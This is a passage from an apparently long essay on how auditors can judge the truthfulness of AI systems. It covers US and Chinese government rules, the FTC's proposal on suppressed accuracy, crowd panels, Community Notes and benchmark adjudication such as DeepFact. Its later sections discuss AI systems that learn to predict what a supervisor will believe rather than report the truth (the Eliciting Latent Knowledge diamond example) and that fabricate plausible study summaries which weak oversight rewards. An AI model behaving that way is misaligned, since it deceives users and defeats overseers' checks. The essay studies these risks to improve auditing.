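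This lean does not show that the left is more often right. Many of the test statements recommend a policy, and a recommendation is not true or false in the way a temperature reading is, so a model that scores "the government should strengthen unions" above its opposite has not detected a fact. On climate, the lean could partly reflect the evidence, because one party's politicians more often dispute findings that scientists accept. The experiment does not show how much of the lean comes from the evidence. Splitting each statement into factual and evaluative parts, as in the tax example, would help, because accuracy cannot explain a lean on the evaluative parts.

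The reward models of 2024 are now old, but later work found a similar lean in complete systems. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to compare answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the perceived slant fell. A correct answer can seem slanted to most people, so a developer who trained on these ratings would be training models to give answers that people find acceptable, which are not necessarily correct.

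### The US government's orders on AI and truth

Governments have begun to set their own requirements for truthful AI. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. According to Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026), it barred federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The first of the order's two principles requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. An auditor who judges AI statements by the facts could accept all of these requirements.

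The second principle requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) quotes the order's list of objectionable ideas: "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Some of these involve factual claims that researchers can test, such as the claim that employers call back equally qualified applicants at different rates depending on the race their names suggest. The government has listed the topic as ideology in advance, which makes it harder for a supplier to report such evidence, whatever it shows.

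The White House budget office issued guidance on "unbiased AI" on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement procedures. It tells agencies to ask suppliers for a way to report outputs that break the principles, and for documents such as a model's acceptable use policy and a summary of its training and tests. This avoids naming an official judge of truth, but an agency can end a contract over a breach and charge the supplier for removing the system. To do so, it would have to compare particular outputs with some standard. The guidance does not require suppliers to hand over sensitive technical data. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, objects that agencies cannot inspect training data or the sources a model retrieves.

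The order has sympathisers outside the government. An opinion article, RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict* (2025), argues that Washington's purchases will shape how the market values accuracy and neutrality. Even the three civil liberties groups accept that the order may be lawful for models the government buys, because a government can generally choose which speech to adopt as its own. They object to applying the same ideas to everyone else's models.

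Trump took a step in that direction in a second order on 11 December 2025, which gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". That phrase implies that a model's outputs are truthful until a state interferes. Trump's main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that the law did not expressly require companies to embed ideological bias, and that Colorado has since repealed and replaced it.

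### The FTC's proposal on suppressed accuracy

On 1 July 2026, almost four months late, the FTC released a proposed policy statement on AI accuracy, after its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments. The statement is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC argues that AI companies have for years marketed their systems, explicitly or implicitly, as giving the best answer they can, and that consumers rely on this. The FTC concludes that a company deceives users if it deliberately makes its system favour some other aim over accuracy without telling them. Its example is a developer who trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in a factual answer.

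A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aim, but a line in the terms of service is not enough. The further the aim departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. The National Law Review (2026) lists avoiding controversial topics among the aims the FTC counts as steering. A developer whose system declines to take sides on open questions might therefore need to disclose this prominently.

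The FTC exempts hallucinations, meaning false outputs that result from technical limits. This makes its proposal almost the reverse of the scheme of Evans and colleagues, in which the reason for a negligent falsehood is irrelevant:

| Case | Scheme of Evans and colleagues | FTC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A system invents a court case that comparable systems would have recognised as fictitious | Negligent falsehood | No violation on this ground alone |
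| A developer secretly trains a system to give a historical figure that the developer believes is wrong | Negligent falsehood, if the system could have recognised the error | Deception |
| The same, with a prominent disclosure | Still a negligent falsehood | Probably no deception |

So the FTC could leave most false statements alone, including those that do the most harm. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* notes that the agency has no test for telling an honest mistake from a deliberate one, and that AI systems already give different answers to the same question. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm article, adds that developers partly choose how often their systems hallucinate, because they decide when a system should guess and when it should admit uncertainty. A system that guesses more will answer more questions and get more of them wrong. A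 developer who sets the threshold for guessing to please users, and accepts less accuracy as a result, has made a design choice that looks like steering.

More broadly, ZwillGen argues that no neutral model exists to compare with. After its first round of training, a language model predicts likely text, and developers make it more factual only by training it further. The FTC's test is whether a company designed a system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". This assumes that a better output exists, which is true for the date of a battle but not always for a question of judgment. When the firm asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century, it got three defensible lists, all of which included Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King.

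Critics, including the National Consumer Law Center in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, also dispute that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. ZwillGen gives the example of face recognition, which early on worked well for white men and badly for many others. Suppose a system is right for 99% of the people in a group that makes up four fifths of its users, and for 80% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 95.2%. If retraining raises accuracy for the smaller group to 95% and lowers it for the larger group to 98.5%, overall accuracy rises to 97.8%. The FTC's worry still has some basis, because if a system's predictions are already as accurate as the data allow, changing them to equalise results between groups can make them less accurate. Only testing the particular system can show whether reducing bias has made it more or less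 accurate.

### Can a regulator police accuracy claims without judging accuracy?

The FTC says it would be enforcing what companies tell their customers. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, reply that the agency "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". They cite a 2004 petition asking the FTC to investigate Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then chairman, declined because the agency could not evaluate the petition without evaluating the news. Encyclopedia publishers promised accuracy and freedom from bias for a century, but the FTC sued them only over sales practices.

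The US Federal Trade Commission has acted on the contents of publications in a few cases about health. In 1967 it found that the publisher Rodale had falsely advertised a book as enabling readers to prevent most diseases, but said it was not challenging the truth of the book itself. Szóka and colleagues accept that an AI company that made such a promise today might be liable, but they think the words "accurate" and "objective" are too vague to create that liability.

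Moriarty reads the proposal more narrowly, taking the FTC's legal argument to cover claims about AI models, not claims by them. On this reading, a company could make its chatbot as progressive as it liked if it did not suggest otherwise. But the FTC also infers from ordinary marketing that every company has promised freedom from ideology, which Moriarty doubts. The agency itself once declined to treat pure silence as deception because doing so would leave the concept with almost no limits.

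This reading still leaves the FTC a workable case. Suppose internal emails show that a developer believed one casualty figure for a war, trained its model to give another, and advertised the model as giving the most accurate answer available. The FTC could prove deception from the emails without establishing how many people died. It would be judging the company's honesty, as Evans and colleagues define it. Without such emails, it would have to show that the output was worse, which requires a reference standard. ZwillGen suggests asking companies for evidence behind their own performance claims, as the FTC already does with advertisers.

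Public Knowledge and its two co-signatories ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers, with an agency able to demand a permanent disclaimer from any paper it thought had put an undisclosed ideology ahead of accuracy. They warn that a future commission could use the power against answers on climate science or vaccine safety. The CDC's changes to its vaccine page show how quickly an agency's idea of accuracy can change. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional "Ideological Bias" Proposal* (2026) quotes a foundation lawyer as saying that the Constitution forbids a "Federal Truth Commission".

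In its announcement, the FTC (2026) presents the proposal as a way to hold companies to reasonable expectations of objectivity and to stop states from forcing them to distort outputs. FDD calls it an important step. The R Street Institute (2026) shares the concern about conflicting state laws but opposes "algorithmic speech policing". Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argue that replacing many regulators with one does not help if the result still burdens expression.

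The comment period closed on 31 July. PYMNTS later reported that the FTC had not finalised the statement or given a date for doing so. DiResta still calls it a proposal in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, a podcast for companies. Even a final version would only announce how the agency intends to apply existing law.

### China's rules on generated content

China's government has given itself a more direct role. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion of state power. The April 2023 draft also required generated content to be true and accurate. Under the final text, providers must instead take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, a requirement that a language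 model can satisfy.

A technical standard from February 2024 shows how providers test for compliance. It lists 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values. Inaccuracy comes near the end, for specialised uses such as medical services. The standard describes it as content that seriously conflicts with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. Providers must sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The system must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

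The reference for medicine is close to expert consensus, but for politics it is the position of the state, and a refusal often counts as the right answer. A chatbot that declines to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square can pass, so an outside auditor cannot judge from the pass whether the system is truthful. The second set of questions is still sensible, because it stops a provider from passing by refusing everything.

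### How the US government scored DeepSeek

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI reported that these models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models used for comparison. Two months earlier, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for testing whether Chinese models align with the party's talking points.

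Such a test checks answers against a list of narratives. To put a narrative on the list, an auditor must judge that the party promotes it and that it is inaccurate or misleading. Official Chinese statements can establish that the party promotes it, but the second judgement needs independent evidence, because governments also promote true claims. For example, Chinese officials often say that the country has lifted nearly 800 million people out of extreme poverty, and the World Bank gives a similar figure. A chatbot that repeats this claim is echoing a state narrative, but it is also roughly right by the World Bank's measure. Whether an answer is misleading is harder to judge than whether it is inaccurate, because that depends on what the answer leaves out and how much context a reader needs.

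A fourfold difference is much more serious if it means 12% against 3% than if it means 2% against 0.5%. American models are also not a neutral baseline. FDD cites a 2026 Nature paper by Waight and colleagues as showing that language models give more favourable coverage to countries with little press freedom. FDD's own study found state-aligned media overrepresented in American models' answers about international conflicts. State outlets publish a great deal and seldom charge for it, so models can easily retrieve their articles.

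The finding may well be right, given what Chinese law requires of DeepSeek. To make it convincing outside the United States, CAISI could publish the evidence against each narrative and ask specialists from several countries to mark which narratives they consider inaccurate. It could also run the same test on false or misleading narratives promoted by the US government. If American models repeated those four times as often as DeepSeek did, the result would show that models tend to repeat their home country's official line.

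FDD proposes that AI systems label answers that rely heavily on an adversarial state's media, and notes that nobody would need to decide whether the information is true. That is an advantage, but readers may think the label means an answer is false. The answer could still be accurate, since a state news agency can correctly report its own government's decisions.

### Politically mixed panels

If no government can be trusted as the reference, an auditor could ask people from both political sides. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Jennifer Allen, Antonio Arechar and colleagues (2021) took 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. They asked 1,128 Americans to rate the articles' accuracy from the headline and first sentences, and three professional fact-checkers to rate each article after researching it. The average rating of a small, politically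 balanced group of laypeople correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another.

This is encouraging for cheap screening, but the reference was again the fact-checkers' ratings, and the fact-checkers agreed only moderately with one another, with an average correlation of about 0.6. The study shows that a mixed crowd can stand in for fact-checkers on such articles, but it doesn't establish whether either group was right.

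A panel's results also depend on how it combines the votes. Suppose ten Democrats and ten Republicans judge a true claim that embarrasses Republicans, and nine Democrats and four Republicans accept it. The claim passes by a simple majority, 13 to 7, but fails if the rule requires a majority of each party. Requiring a majority of each party protects both sides from being outvoted, but it also lets either side block facts it dislikes.

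Political balance does not correct errors that both sides share. If Democrats and Republicans all believed that stress causes stomach ulcers, they would agree on a false verdict. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories quote a similar warning by David Rozado and Philip Tetlock that even a representative group of the human raters who help train AI systems will probably reproduce the assumptions of its society and time.

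An auditor could test whether a panel tracks truth by giving it claims about figures that an agency has collected but not yet published, half of them awkward for one party and half for the other. The panel would have to be right much more often than chance, and about equally often on both halves. A panel that did well only when the answer was comfortable for both sides would be measuring acceptability rather than truth.

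### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, built agreement across viewpoints into software. Users write notes to add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. The site shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik and colleagues (2022) describe the core of the method in *Birdwatch*, named after the programme's first title. The software predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

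predicted rating = *μ* + *i<sub>u</sub>* + *i<sub>n</sub>* + *f<sub>u</sub>* × *f<sub>n</sub>*

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i<sub>u</sub>* is how generous the user is, and *f<sub>u</sub>* and *f<sub>n</sub>* are the viewpoints of the user and the note, which the software infers from voting patterns. The remaining term, *i<sub>n</sub>*, is the note's appeal beyond what viewpoint can explain. In the published version, a note needed an *i<sub>n</sub>* of about 0.4.

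Suppose *μ* and *i<sub>u</sub>* add up to 0.4, and users have viewpoints of +1 or −1. One note gets an average rating of 0.9 from the first group and 0.1 from the second. The equations give *f<sub>n</sub>* = 0.4 and *i<sub>n</sub>* = 0.1, so the site does not show it. Another note gets 0.9 from both groups, which gives *i<sub>n</sub>* = 0.5, and everyone sees it. (The real software also shrinks these estimates towards zero.)

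The formula does not measure whether a note is true, so the method works as a truth standard only if people who usually disagree tend to agree on accurate notes. There is good evidence, on one subject, that the notes that get through are accurate. In a research letter in JAMA, Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) judged 97.5% of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate.

However, accurate notes are often not shown to all users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group that X had sued over earlier research, reported in *Rated Not Helpful* that this was true of accurate notes on 209 of 283 misleading posts (74%) about US elections. The group chose the posts and judged the notes itself, so 74% is not a reliable rate for the whole site. But an auditor can clearly infer very little from the absence of a note.

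A better test would compare the notes that X shows with those it holds back. Specialists would check random samples of both for accuracy, without knowing which notes had been shown. If 97% of the displayed notes and 60% of the others were accurate, X's display rule would be selecting for truth. If the figures were 97% and 95%, the rule would be selecting almost entirely for acceptability, and an auditor could get nearly the same accuracy by showing every note.

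### Several competing evaluators

A society could let several evaluators publish rival verdicts on the same AI systems instead of asking opponents to agree. No single body could then impose its mistakes, and a developer could challenge one evaluator by citing another's reasons.

Rivals can differ even if they use the same rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three AI models to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Each pair agreed about 70% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance was only 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the text. The models were judging compliance in deliberately difficult cases, so the figures are weak evidence about agreement on facts, but they suggest that a shared rulebook will not by itself produce shared verdicts.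 Publishing such disagreements would show which passages of the rulebook to rewrite.

The protection competition gives depends on who picks the evaluator. Suppose three evaluators each wrongly pass a false claim 10% of the time, independently of one another. A developer who may advertise any pass has a 27% chance of getting one. Requiring all three to pass the claim cuts that chance to 0.1%, but if each evaluator also wrongly fails 10% of true claims, this rule would block 27% of true claims. Requiring two passes out of three keeps both error rates just below 3%. As with expert panels, this protection would be weaker if the evaluators shared sources.

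Customers could also pick the evaluator whose politics they share. Competition would then reward verdicts that please an audience, as it can for news channels. To check for this, each evaluator could publish probabilities for a common list of claims that later records, such as next year's official crime figures, will settle. The penalty for each claim would be the square of the error, so a 90% probability would incur a penalty of 0.01 if the claim turned out true and 0.81 if it turned out false. After a few hundred claims, anyone could see which evaluators had the lowest average penalty and whether they were gaining customers.

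## What an auditor should do when the AI may be right and the reference wrong

Rival evaluators can correct one another only if at least one of them can check the claim. Evans and colleagues consider the case where none can because the AI system understands the topic better than they do. Penalising such claims would deny users the benefit of the system's knowledge, but accepting them would let the system lie freely.

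Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how often an AI evaluator rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones. They wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, an experimental type, and computed the answers from 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems then produced 4,530 answers, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 graded. Claude graded 99.4% of them correctly when it had the computed answers. Without the computed answers, it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones. Only a fifth of the systems' answers were correct, so nearly four in ten of those Claude accepted were wrong. Giving Claude eight passages from the scientific literature hardly helped, because eight passages cannot confirm a median over hundreds of devices.

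### Rewarding what people would believe

The dilemma gets worse if developers train on the verdicts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, explains why with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The diamond's owner sees only a camera feed and trains the system to answer questions about the diamond. The system could learn to report what it knows or to predict what the owner would conclude from the feed. Both earn the same reward when the feed is accurate. But if a thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the owner will reward a system that predicts the owner's belief and penalise one that reports the theft.

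A flawed answer key also gives AI systems an incentive to predict its mistakes, because a system that does so can outscore a more truthful one. Better-informed people could write a more accurate key, but it would still be wrong on questions where they are all mistaken.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, give a formal argument about supervisors who lack the resources to check a system's claims. Suppose a user asks what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded about mitochondria. An honest system should summarise the study if it exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. A supervisor who sees only the text and lacks the resources to look up the study will reward a plausible summary equally in both cases, so training on that reward cannot teach the system to treat them differently.

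The argument assumes that the supervisor never checks such claims. Mason and Anand apply it to systems in use rather than to training, because people who prepare training data can spend much longer on each item. An auditor can also weaken the assumption by checking a few claims at random. If the auditor fully investigates one claim in 50 and multiplies the penalty by 50, the expected penalty for inventing a study is the same as if the auditor investigated every claim. This works only for claims an investigation can settle.

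Asking the system how sure it is may not help the auditor choose which claims to investigate. In four families of open models, Mason and Anand found that self-reported confidence tended to be higher for fabricated answers than for correct ones. A better measure was how widely the model spread its probability over possible next words. Given a random correct answer and a random fabricated one, this measure ranked them in the right order about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it ranked invented citations in the wrong order more often than not, and an auditor can use it only if the developer provides the probabilities.

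Evans and colleagues suggest two ways to trust claims that nobody can check individually. Auditors could verify that a developer used a training method known to produce truthful systems, or have AI systems they already trust evaluate the others. Either way, the trust has to be based on how systems performed on claims that people could check. Evans and colleagues think it is very unclear whether a system trained to be truthful on those claims would stay truthful on the rest.

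### A procedure for disputed verdicts

A reviewer with enough time and evidence can settle many disputes. If an AI system contradicts the reference and gives evidence, the auditor should mark the verdict as disputed and order an adjudication. Any penalty should be reversible in the meantime.

Reviewers who had no part in the original verdict should receive two files in random order, one arguing for the reference answer and one for the AI system's answer. Both files should list their sources and have the same format and length, and neither should reveal its origin. Otherwise some reviewers will defer to the official answer, and others will be swayed by the AI system's fluent writing.

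Huang and colleagues did something similar when DeepFact-Eval, their AI system for verifying claims, contradicted the labels in older datasets, including SciFact, which tests whether scientific abstracts support particular claims. For some of the disputes, experts compared two files without knowing which came from SciFact and which from DeepFact-Eval.

An adjudication can have four outcomes, shown here with examples from that study:

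| Outcome | Example | Change to the key | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system is wrong | Six of the ten SciFact disputes that experts decided after comparing the files | None | The verdict stands |
| The key is wrong | The label "true" for the claim that an in-memory database does not save data to disk, when many do | Replace the answer | Every system's answer needs a new score |
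| Both answers are defensible | Whether the Lawson shop chain dates from 1975, which fits the Japanese company but not the American dairy store it grew out of | Accept both answers, or reword the question | Both answers pass, or every system answers the new question |
| Unresolved | Seven SciFact disputes on which the experts were not confident enough to decide | Mark the item as open | Leave the item out |

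Reviewers need the last two options because a forced choice would turn ambiguous questions and guesses into new errors in the answer key. The auditor should also track how many items remain unresolved, because if reviewers set aside every hard question, the benchmark will no longer test the topics on which AI systems might know more than people.

After correcting the key, the auditor should release it under a new version number and use it to rescore the stored answers of every system. If only the system whose answer led to the dispute gets a new score, it gains an advantage over rivals that gave the same answer. The auditor should also publish the version number with the results, so that nobody compares scores from different versions.

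The auditor should also publish a log of corrections that lists the old answer, the new one, the evidence, the date and the effect on each system's score. Outsiders can then see whether the corrections favour one developer. If the benchmark's questions are secret, the auditor could publish each entry when its question is retired and report totals until then.

### Testing the procedure on DeepFact

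Huang and colleagues used a version of this procedure to build their DeepFact benchmark, whose claims come from long research reports by AI systems. PhD students wrote research questions in fields where they had published, such as public health and control theory, and each chose three of the resulting reports to check. The test set has 621 claims from 15 reports, which implies five students.

To measure the experts' accuracy, the researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the others. They made 120 of these by inserting an error, such as a misattributed citation or a reversed cause and effect, into a real sentence. The experts knew about the hidden test and had to pass it to receive full pay. They first judged the claims alone. In three more rounds, they saw an AI agent's verdict and reasons, and changed the label only if the agent had the stronger case. The researchers did not tell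 them how good the agents were.

| Round | What the experts did | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Judged alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | Audited SmolAgents, running on GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | Audited DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | Audited DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

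The three audits together took about half as long as the initial labelling, and the two benchmark splits took more than 400 hours in total. Auditing only some of the disputes would have taken less time. In a simulation, auditing a random three quarters of them in each round gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, and auditing half gave 85.3%.

The published percentages for the first audit correspond to these numbers of hidden claims:

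| Before the audit | Claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The agent alone was right on 104 of the 143 claims and the experts on 87. In 2021 Evans and colleagues could assume that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question, but here individual specialists with limited time did not. The experts were better at judging disputes, settling 51 of the 63 correctly. The agent talked them out of a right answer four times.

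The audit corrected none of the 16 claims that both got wrong. Later agents must have exposed some of these errors, because only 13 of the 143 labels were still wrong at the end. An auditor should therefore invite challenges from several systems that are likely to make different mistakes.

Since 120 of the hidden claims contained planted errors, an expert who rejected every claim would have scored 84% accuracy. Some of the improvement in accuracy could therefore come from experts becoming more willing to reject claims, which would lead to more mistakes on ordinary claims, most of which are supported. The experts also reviewed the same claims four times, and the extra time may have helped even without the agents.

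DeepFact-Eval's score on the benchmark needs similar caution because the verifier raised the challenges in the last two rounds, and so helped determine the labels later used to compare it with SAFE and other verifiers. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the challenger's tendencies. They plan to run a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels, and to keep using hidden claims to detect any decline in quality.

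They also tested whether AI agents could replace the experts as auditors. On the hidden claims, an agent that judged between its own verdicts and another agent's was more accurate than the other agent alone. A strong agent auditing a weak one did about as well as a weak agent auditing a strong one. The researchers conclude that the available evidence limits such audits more than the auditor's skill does, so better agents would be more useful for finding new evidence than for judging disputes.

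### What the re-checks of older datasets found

On the older datasets, Huang and colleagues re-checked only claims on which DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the label:

| Dataset | Claims tested | Disagreements | Result of the re-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 29 | In 12, the dataset's evidence did not support its label. In the other 17, experts favoured the label in six and DeepFact-Eval in four, and could not decide seven. |
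| ExpertQA | 200 | 90 | 14 were not checkable claims. Experts judged 30 of the rest and sided with DeepFact-Eval in 28. |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 36 | The researchers attributed 32 to unreliable labels. |

The researchers estimate that DeepFact-Eval's true accuracy was 94.7% on SciFact, rather than 84.6%, and 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench, rather than 82.0%. But if 32 of the 36 Factcheck-Bench disagreements were due to wrong labels, its accuracy there should be 98%.

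The SciFact estimate favours DeepFact-Eval because it credits the system in all 12 cases of unsuitable evidence, even though a badly supported label can still be right. The system did have the better answer on the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. SciFact labelled this claim true because of a Swedish study that found no convincing link with common variants of the gene, but other research has linked a rare variant to higher risk.

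The re-check also left out the 159 SciFact claims on which DeepFact-Eval agreed with the label. If both were wrong on eight of these (5%), the system's accuracy would be about 90% rather than 94.7%.

### Errors that the key and the AI share

Medical researchers call this method discrepant analysis, and in the 1990s they used it to evaluate new laboratory tests for chlamydia. The older method, growing the bacteria in a culture, missed many infections, so researchers used a third test on the samples where the new test and the culture disagreed. The statistician Alula Hadgu criticised the practice in the Lancet in 1996. The re-check could raise the new test's score but never lower it, because the score rose when the third test agreed with the new test and stayed the same when it agreed with the culture.

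AI benchmarks have the same problem. Suppose a key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 items. A model gives the key's wrong answer on 20 of them and the true answer on the other 30. It also makes 30 mistakes of its own where the key is right. The auditor re-checks all 60 disagreements and decides every one correctly:

| | Before the re-check | After the re-check | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers marked false, or actually false | 60 | 30 | 50 |
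| Falsity rate | 6% | 3% | 5% |

The re-check has corrected 30 errors in the key, but 20 falsehoods still count as true. The key is now more accurate, but the model's recorded rate of falsehoods has gone from one percentage point too high to two points too low.

The remedy is to re-check a random sample of the agreements too. If the auditor draws 300 of the 940, they should expect to find about six shared errors. That suggests about 19 among all 940 and a total falsity rate of 4.9%, though with a sample this size the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.7% to 7%. This takes 360 reviews instead of 1,000, but it leaves most of the shared errors in the key. If the auditor needs a correct key as well as a good estimate, a second AI system with different training can help find more of these errors, because the items on which it contradicts both the key and the first model are the most suspect.

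Reviewers can also miss shared errors, especially if they learned the subject from the same textbooks. The auditor can estimate how often this happens by mixing claims with planted errors into the review without telling reviewers which they are. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors, the auditor should divide the number of shared errors found by 0.8. The true number may be higher still, since planted errors are probably easier to spot than false beliefs the reviewers hold themselves.

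### Working without a gold standard

Medical researchers have other ways to evaluate a test when there is no perfect test to compare it with. They can combine several imperfect tests under a fixed rule, such as counting a patient as infected if at least two of three tests are positive. They can also ask a panel of doctors to diagnose each patient from all the available information, including how the illness developed later. They apply the rule or the panel to all patients or a random sample, because using it only for disagreements would bring back the bias. An auditor could likewise accept a claim if two of three named sources support it, and reopen it when later evidence arrives.

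Statisticians can also estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this in 1979, using doctors' assessments as their example. In a simplified version, three judges label the same claims true or false. Each judge is as accurate on true claims as on false ones and is right more often than not, and their errors are independent. Write *c*<sub>12</sub> for the share of claims on which judges 1 and 2 agree, and *a*<sub>1</sub> for judge 1's accuracy. Then

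(2*a*<sub>1</sub> − 1)² = (2*c*<sub>12</sub> − 1)(2*c*<sub>13</sub> − 1) / (2*c*<sub>23</sub> − 1)

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of claims, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The right side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2*a*<sub>1</sub> − 1 is 0.8. The auditor can therefore calculate that judge 1 is right 90% of the time without knowing whether any particular claim is true.

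This method can fail because it assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If judges 1 and 2 share some errors, they might agree on 80% of claims with no change in either's accuracy. The formula would then give judge 1's accuracy as about 95% instead of 90%. Language models trained on much the same text probably share errors, so an auditor who uses them as judges will tend to overestimate their accuracy.

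Without assuming independence, an auditor can prove much less. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two experts who give different answers to a question with one right answer cannot both be right, while two who agree could both be right or both wrong. In the example with 1,000 items, the key and the model disagree on 60, so they must have at least 60 errors between them, and at least one of the two is wrong on 30 or more. The true total is 100 because they also share 20 errors, each counted twice, which the disagreements alone cannot reveal.

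Some patterns of disagreement are more informative. Corrada-Emmanuel studied two graders, GPT-4 and a group of researchers, who judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers, calling each pair a win for one side or a tie. Using only the number of times each grader gave each label, he found that no possible answer key would let both be right more than 46% of the time on all three labels. At least one grader must therefore have been poor at recognising at least one kind of result, though the method cannot identify which grader or which kind.

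An auditor can also treat the answer key as one more test taker, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) suggests in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. If two AI judges are consistent with each other but not with the key, either the key or the judges could be at fault. Corrada-Emmanuel compares this consistency test to a smoke alarm, which signals a problem without identifying its cause. The test misses errors that the judges and the key all share. It can also give a false warning on an ambiguous question, because two different answers may both be right.

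### Claims that need no consensus

An auditor can check some claims without understanding the topic as well as the AI system does. Formal proofs are the clearest example. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a small, well-tested program checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before. If a proof passes, it doesn't matter that a language model wrote it or that no mathematician has followed the argument.

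The auditor still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in English. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula that looks right may state something different from what its author intended. The auditor must also check that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. A mathematician can do both much faster than checking a long proof, because they only need to read the statement, the definitions and the list of assumptions.

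Other manuscripts in the release have no formal proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these could contain errors. An auditor should give no verdict on such a result until mathematicians have reviewed it or somebody has formalised the proof. Marking it false because it contradicts what experts expected could discard a correct result, and accepting it because the other proofs passed could let errors through.

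Computations can also replace consensus. Han and colleagues didn't have to ask solar cell researchers for the answers to their questions, because a program calculated them from the records. They call this ground truth mathematically absolute, which goes too far. If somebody copied a device's efficiency incorrectly from a paper, the program will compute a precise but wrong answer, so people still have to judge whether the records are right.

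An auditor can ask the AI system for its calculation as well as its answer. One of the six systems in that study answered by querying the database. Claude, grading without the key, accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers. That fell to 26% when Claude could read the queries and their results, because it could then notice mistakes such as computing a mean when the question asked for a median. This error rate is still far too high for an auditor to rely on the check, so running a correct query independently would be better.

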